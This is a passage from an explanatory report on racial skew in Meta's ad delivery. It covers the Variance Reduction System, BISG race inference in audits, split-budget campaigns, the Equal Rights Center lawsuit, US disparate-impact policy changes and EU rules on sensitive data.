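Imana and colleagues couldn't observe the eligible ratio, so they used the average delivery ratio of their own VRS ads, which was 42% Black. Comparing ads with their own average makes them look consistent and would hide any error that affected all of them equally. But a separate estimate put the matched audience at about 43% Black, which makes a large common error unlikely. The ads would also have skewed differently without VRS. If VRS had removed only a third of that skew, the hair-product ad should have stayed well above the average and the golf ad well below it.

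The result is therefore evidence against the worst case in the table, at least in these audiences. It doesn't show that VRS serves all Black users equally, because the test pooled the Black voters whom BISG would label correctly with those it would label white. Gains for the first group could hide a loss for the second. An auditor could separate the two groups by running the four-cell design for testing delivery with VRS on.

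Turning VRS on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. The hair-product ad, which normally reaches mostly Black women, reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses, without anyone gaining.

VRS may not account for all of the extra cost. Meta says it removes certain inputs from the models for housing, employment and credit ads, which could make predictions less accurate and delivery more expensive. The removed inputs probably don't explain the fall in racial skew, because Imana and colleagues also declared the hair-product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad. Those copies still reached audiences that were 55–60% Black, compared with 60–65% for the undeclared ad and 43–44% for the ad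 declared as housing.

That comparison also suggests that Meta's voluntary extension of VRS was much weaker than the version the court oversaw. But the comparison is based on one ad and three audiences, so VRS may work better on other employment and credit ads.

Imana and colleagues also object to the targets themselves. Variance is calculated from impressions, so an ad that one woman sees 100 times and 100 men see once each counts as perfectly balanced. Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally towards coverage, however many people it reaches. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Nothing in the evaluation indicates that Meta did this. Ebadolahi proposes minimum standards that would close these gaps by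 measuring how many people an ad reaches and covering campaigns of every size.

### Splitting the budget instead

As an alternative to VRS, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS, again in 36 tests. Splitting the budget reached more people in every group in the great majority of tests, and cost less per person reached. An advertiser could also understand a split budget far more easily than a hidden multiplier on each bid.

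It probably costs less because each small campaign can reach the cheapest viewers within its own group, whereas VRS pays extra to win particular auctions. Imana and colleagues point out that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups may cost more to reach.

The larger problem is that the experiment used recorded race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers by inferring race, as it already does for VRS. With the North Carolina error rates from the audit example, about half the people in the "Black" campaign would not be Black, and 14% of those in the "white" campaign would be Black. If the two campaigns reached equal numbers of people, only 32% of the combined audience would be Black. Delivery could also favour white users within the "Black" campaign, and the method would not detect this. Budget-splitting therefore depends on accurate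 racial labels at least as much as VRS does.

### Why Meta infers race, and what else it could use

Austin says Meta uses BISG and adds noise to protect privacy, and he describes BISG as a widely used method. According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database contains neither self-reported nor inferred race. The system infers race for a batch, keeps the noisy totals, and never gives the controller a label for an individual. The noise is meant to stop anyone from tracing the totals back to a particular person.

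Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise protects much, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG themselves. The noise does make oversight harder. If an outside test disagrees with Meta's figures, Meta can attribute the difference to noise, and nobody else can check that explanation without the noise settings.

The settlement records BISG as Meta's proposal but permits other methods that would reasonably allow VRS to work. Meta could instead ask users their race, as it has begun to do on a voluntary basis. Self-report would supply true race, including for the people BISG misclassifies, but only some users would answer, and they might behave differently from the rest.

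A small number of volunteers would not be enough to measure the racial makeup of each ad's audience. If 2% of users reported their race, an ad with 1,000 viewers would have about 20 whose race Meta knew. When 13% of viewers are Black, an estimate of that share from 20 people has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is too large to check the ad against a 5% or 10% threshold.

Volunteers could be much more useful for training the controller, because training pools impressions from every ad. Training on self-reported race would not teach the controller BISG's mistakes about Black users in rich areas. Meta could also pool volunteers' data across thousands of ads to check whether VRS helps Black users whom BISG labels white as much as it helps other Black users.

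LinkedIn has described a compromise that combines BISG with a small survey of members who reported their own race, using encryption and added noise to keep individual answers private. The survey can correct BISG's average errors on that platform, which a census table can't do. This correction would make the measured variance more accurate, but it would improve the controller's training only if the survey also captured how errors vary with behaviour and neighbourhood.

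### After court oversight

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. The order to run VRS, the court's power to enforce it and the four-monthly reviews all depended on that term, as did the government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations. The agreement does not provide for a later review.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS still runs or whether anyone now checks it. Meta had previously updated Austin's statement with news about the system, but in July 2026 the statement had no notice that VRS had stopped or changed. This is only weak evidence that VRS continues. The term covered ten full reporting periods, but the Department's web page on the case lists only five reviews, and the Department last updated it in January 2025.

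An auditor can check for VRS without Meta's help by repeating part of the external evaluation. Running three pairs of hair-product ads, with one copy in each pair declared as a housing ad, would cost $120 at the original budget. If the undeclared copies still reach an audience that is over 60% Black and the declared copies reach one with a racial mix close to that of the matched audience, a system like VRS is still correcting delivery. If both copies reach the same racial mix, Meta has probably switched VRS off for housing ads or weakened it to the level of its employment and credit version.

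## Judging what a finding of skew means in law

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, as when a landlord turns away applicants because they are Black. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one racial group more than others without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A landlord who rejects everyone with an arrest record may be liable for disparate impact if the rule shuts out more Black applicants and does little to protect the building.

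Ad delivery that relies on behaviour fits neither theory well. An employer who avoids certain ZIP codes in order to avoid Black applicants is treating people by race, and courts have long recognised this. But the patterns in Meta's embeddings emerged in training because they predict clicks, and nobody is known to have chosen them for such a reason. In *Feeney*, a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, proof that Meta knew of a racial skew and left it in place would not be enough on its own to show a discriminatory purpose. However, *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, and a statute can require less. A plaintiff can also argue that the absence of a race field is a technicality if predictions differ by race much as they would with one.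 No court appears to have settled which view applies to an ad auction.

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but the plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes the disparity. The defendant can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, and Meta would presumably point to the relevance of its ads. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The Variance Reduction System (VRS) and split budgets are obvious candidates, and the parties would argue over their costs, such as the 12% increase that outside researchers measured with VRS switched on.

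### What an audit can prove with inferred race

A paired-ads audit is weak evidence of disparate treatment, because $D$ measures who saw the ads and not why. Better labels would not change this. A plaintiff would need evidence of what the models use and what the engineers knew, which usually means obtaining internal documents.

Statistics are central to disparate impact claims, and courts accept inferred race in some settings. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a voting-rights judgment against New York's East Ramapo school district that relied on BISG estimates of how racial groups had voted. That case used BISG for groups, but an ad auditor labels individuals, and errors in those labels can move a result across a legal threshold in either direction.

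One such threshold is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Nobody has established that the rule applies to ad delivery, but it illustrates how the size of a measured skew could matter in law. The table applies it to the skewed ad in the earlier North Carolina example, under two assumptions about what delivery follows.

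| | Black delivery rate as a share of the rate for others, by true race | The same ratio by BISG label |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery follows true race | 77% | 92% |
| Delivery follows the BISG label | 90% | 77% |

The first row shows an ad that fails the rule but appears to pass, and the second shows an ad that passes but appears to fail. An auditor who has not tested which assumption holds can offer evidence of a disparity but only a very uncertain estimate of its size.

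Courts often look for a difference of about two standard deviations, which is stricter than the one-sided threshold of 1.64 that Imana and colleagues used. They also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The published correction for inferred race has a false alarm rate of about 26%, so an expert would find it hard to defend under cross-examination, and harder than the uncorrected test.

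### The case against Meta over college ads

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia on 11 February 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), the group alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users. The main evidence in the complaint is the college-ads audit by Imana and colleagues.

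Much of the complaint concerns what Meta could know about a person's race. Meta records which groups users join, including ones such as "DMV Black Entrepreneurs Network" (DMV is the Washington area). It stores photos and lets users choose a skin colour for their avatars. It tracks location through phone signals, uses data about users' friends, and has bought data on income and shopping from brokers. Its tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. The Equal Rights Center adds that Meta once sold advertisers an "African American" affinity category and, after dropping it, kept one called "African-American Culture", which a 2021 study found even more accurate at reaching Black users.

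These allegations make it plausible that race can be recovered from Meta's data, but they don't show that the delivery models recover it. For evidence of what delivery does, the group cites experiments, including the college audit and tests from the Justice Department's 2022 housing case. In those tests, investigators ran 150 housing ads aimed at people living near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. Delivery steered ads for homes in the mostly Black town towards Black users and ads for the mostly white town towards white users, although the audience was similar in income, sex, age and location. Ads picturing a Black family were also less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family.

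The group cites Meta's 2023 white paper as evidence of what the company knew. In it, Meta accepted that personalisation could reproduce historical injustice and said it had taken steps to keep protected characteristics out of the delivery of housing, employment and credit ads. According to the complaint, Meta has not indicated that it intends to do the same for other ads, including those for education.

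The legal claims cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact. D.C.'s Human Rights Act forbids businesses open to the public to deny anyone equal service "wholly or partially" because of "actual or perceived" race. The group alleges that Meta denies equal service on the basis of race "or proxies" for it. Because the Act covers perceived race, a platform that acted on a wrong guess about someone's race could still be liable. If delivery followed BISG labels, the case for disparate treatment would be stronger, even though the skew by true race would be smaller. The group bases its disparate-impact claim on a clause that covers any practice that has the effect of violating the Act's other provisions. It also argues that a breach of the Act in a consumer transaction breaches D.C. consumer protection law too, and that Meta misled users by promising ads chosen for relevance.

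### Why the judge let it proceed

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

Meta argued that the group had not identified any consumers who could sue for themselves. Williams held that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a sufficient class, because D.C. courts have let non-profits sue on behalf of the general public.

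Meta also wanted the judge to apply a narrower part of the Human Rights Act, which forbids advertisements indicating that a business will refuse people service. Williams found that this part didn't fit the group's claim, which was that Meta provided an unequal service, not that it published ads that turned Black customers away. Williams called the claim an "archetypal" allegation under the general ban.

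For disparate impact, Williams required a specific practice and a causal link to the disparity, and found that the allegation that Meta's delivery algorithm steers ads by race met both requirements. This is a generous way to identify a practice, because the algorithm includes embeddings, click predictions, bids and quality scores. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia did not require the group to say which of these causes the skew, which outsiders couldn't do anyway. Federal employment law makes a similar allowance for decision processes whose parts can't be separated.

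Meta's remaining defence was Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Colleges write the ads, so Meta argued that the group was blaming it for their content. Williams disagreed because the alleged harm came from Meta's choice of who sees an ad, not from the ad's content. She followed an earlier D.C. ruling that limits the protection to harms arising from particular third-party content. Other courts have also refused to dismiss claims against Meta on this ground. The ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules that Meta Can't Evade Liability* reports that a California appeal court allowed gender and age claims over Facebook's targeting and delivery tools to proceed. The highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue over features that allegedly addict young people to Instagram, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court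 Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). But the law isn't settled. Some federal appeals courts treat algorithmic recommendation as part of publishing, and neither the US Supreme Court nor D.C.'s highest court had resolved the point when Williams ruled.

Williams did not decide the facts, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a violation. She did not find that Meta's delivery is skewed, that it uses race or a proxy, or that it lacks a justification. She also rejected Meta's argument that the plaintiff had not identified misleading statements, but she did not decide whether any user was misled.

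In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reads the ruling as accepting that both disparate treatment and disparate impact were properly alleged. The reading is fair, but the order contains very little analysis of intent, so it offers little guidance on whether a learned proxy counts as disparate treatment.

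Brody also argues that average differences in taste can't excuse steering, citing a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining cars. The Court held that low average demand from Black passengers didn't justify refusing service to a particular passenger. The comparison is strongest if Meta's models treat people as typical members of their race. It is weaker if the models respond to what each person has clicked on, because two people of the same race can then get quite different ads, whereas the railway openly seated people by race.

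### What the plaintiff still has to prove

Meta complained that the group had not alleged how many Black users in the District received the ads. Williams left this for later, but it could become a serious difficulty. The college audit used voters from North Carolina and Florida. D.C.'s voter file doesn't record race, and the whole District lies in a single one of the market areas that auditors use to tell Black and white recipients apart. The usual paired-ads design therefore can't be limited to D.C. residents.

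The group could instead seek Meta's delivery records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Those records would show who in the District saw which ads, but Meta's user database contains no race field. Someone would still have to infer race or survey users, and experts for each side would dispute the errors described above. But records on individual users would allow better methods than an outside auditor can use.

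The case was apparently still at an early stage in late 2026, with no trial or settlement. Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by 14 August 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in November 2025. In September 2026, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices* still included an appeal for public support and mentioned no later ruling.

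A separate dispute could still end the Equal Rights Center's suit. In a case over scam ads in the same court, Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that D.C. law lets a group sue for consumers only if those consumers could sue on their own, and that Facebook's terms require users to bring disputes in California. Williams did not consider this argument. In June 2026, D.C.'s highest court had two appeals pending over similar clauses. If the court sides with the companies, Meta could try the same argument against the Equal Rights Center, since D.C. courts treat this kind of standing as a limit on their jurisdiction.

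### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have meanwhile moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible in Executive Order 14281, according to Harrold's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

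**Housing.** On 14 January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its rules on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts. HUD (2026) objects that the rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups. A supplemental notice, available by August 2026, would extend the change to recipients of HUD funding. HUD still describes the January rule as a proposal in that notice, and it appears not to have issued a final version since.

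Deleting HUD's disparate-impact rules would not change the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). The Court also warned that a plaintiff must tie a statistical disparity to a policy that caused it. Private plaintiffs can therefore still use an audit of housing ads, but they should expect less help from the government.

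The change has gone further in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had used BISG to check lenders for discrimination, published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removes the "effects test" from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule takes effect on 21 July. The Bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

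A suit in federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the rule, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. In her ruling on Meta, Williams cited a federal appeals decision that merely assumed it does. The statute mainly binds lenders, so even before the rule it was unclear how far it applied to advertising platforms.

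Claims about proxies are still possible after these changes if the plaintiff can show intent. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination but to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because many state laws still require it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Brody sees state consumer law as another route, because a claim of unfair or deceptive practice has its own legal test.

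The new policy could also put attempts to reduce skew at legal risk. VRS changes bids in response to estimated race, so an opponent could call it disparate treatment. Nobody appears to have sued Meta on that ground. But the Bureau cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions when it restricted credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups, and a challenger to VRS would probably cite that decision too.

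### Indirectly sensitive data in Europe

European law raises the separate question of whether a platform may use such data for advertising at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that data are protected as sensitive even if they reveal a trait such as sexual orientation only indirectly. Lithuania required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and published the declarations online. These could name a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case about Meta's collection of data from other websites and apps, the Court added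 that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted to obtain it.

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act relies on the same definition. It bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses these categories of data, even with their consent. In 2024, after civil society groups complained and the European Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined.

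It is harder to judge whether an embedding, a vector of 2,048 unlabelled numbers, is sensitive data than whether group membership is, and no court appears to have ruled on an embedding. On a broad reading, an embedding is sensitive if someone could deduce ethnic origin from it. A successful probe would show that someone could, and under that reading it would be no defence that Meta trained the embedding on clicks. The inputs might also be sensitive if they include, for example, membership of a Black professionals' group.

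The opposing view is that a broad reading would make almost all personal data sensitive. A surname or an address can suggest ethnic origin, so such a reading might outlaw most personalised advertising, and EU lawmakers considered a ban of that kind but chose a narrower one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a middle position in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. It advised that holding a lot of data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait is not automatically covered, provided the platform makes no such inference and takes steps to prevent one. Those guidelines predate both judgments. A Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited the protection to data that directly reveal a trait, but the published proposal left this out.

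The broad reading is closer to what the Court has held, though the Court was dealing with facts that a person could read and interpret. The outcome may depend largely on how well ethnicity can be recovered from a given embedding. A platform that ran the probe would then be producing evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to run it. Article 26(3) could also prevent the use of VRS as a remedy in Europe, because a European version would adjust ads using an estimate of each user's ethnic origin, and the ban has no exception for profiling that aims to make delivery fairer.

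Running BISG on a list of named people creates data about their ethnic origin, even when the guesses are wrong, so auditors covered by the GDPR need an exception too. Explicit consent works for volunteers but not for a list of 30,000 voters. The exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. Uploading a separate list for each inferred group, as a split-budget campaign requires, would also disclose the guesses to the platform. BISG would be hard to reproduce in Europe anyway, because many countries' censuses don't record race. Researchers there may do better to recruit volunteers or apply for platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to study risks, including discrimination.
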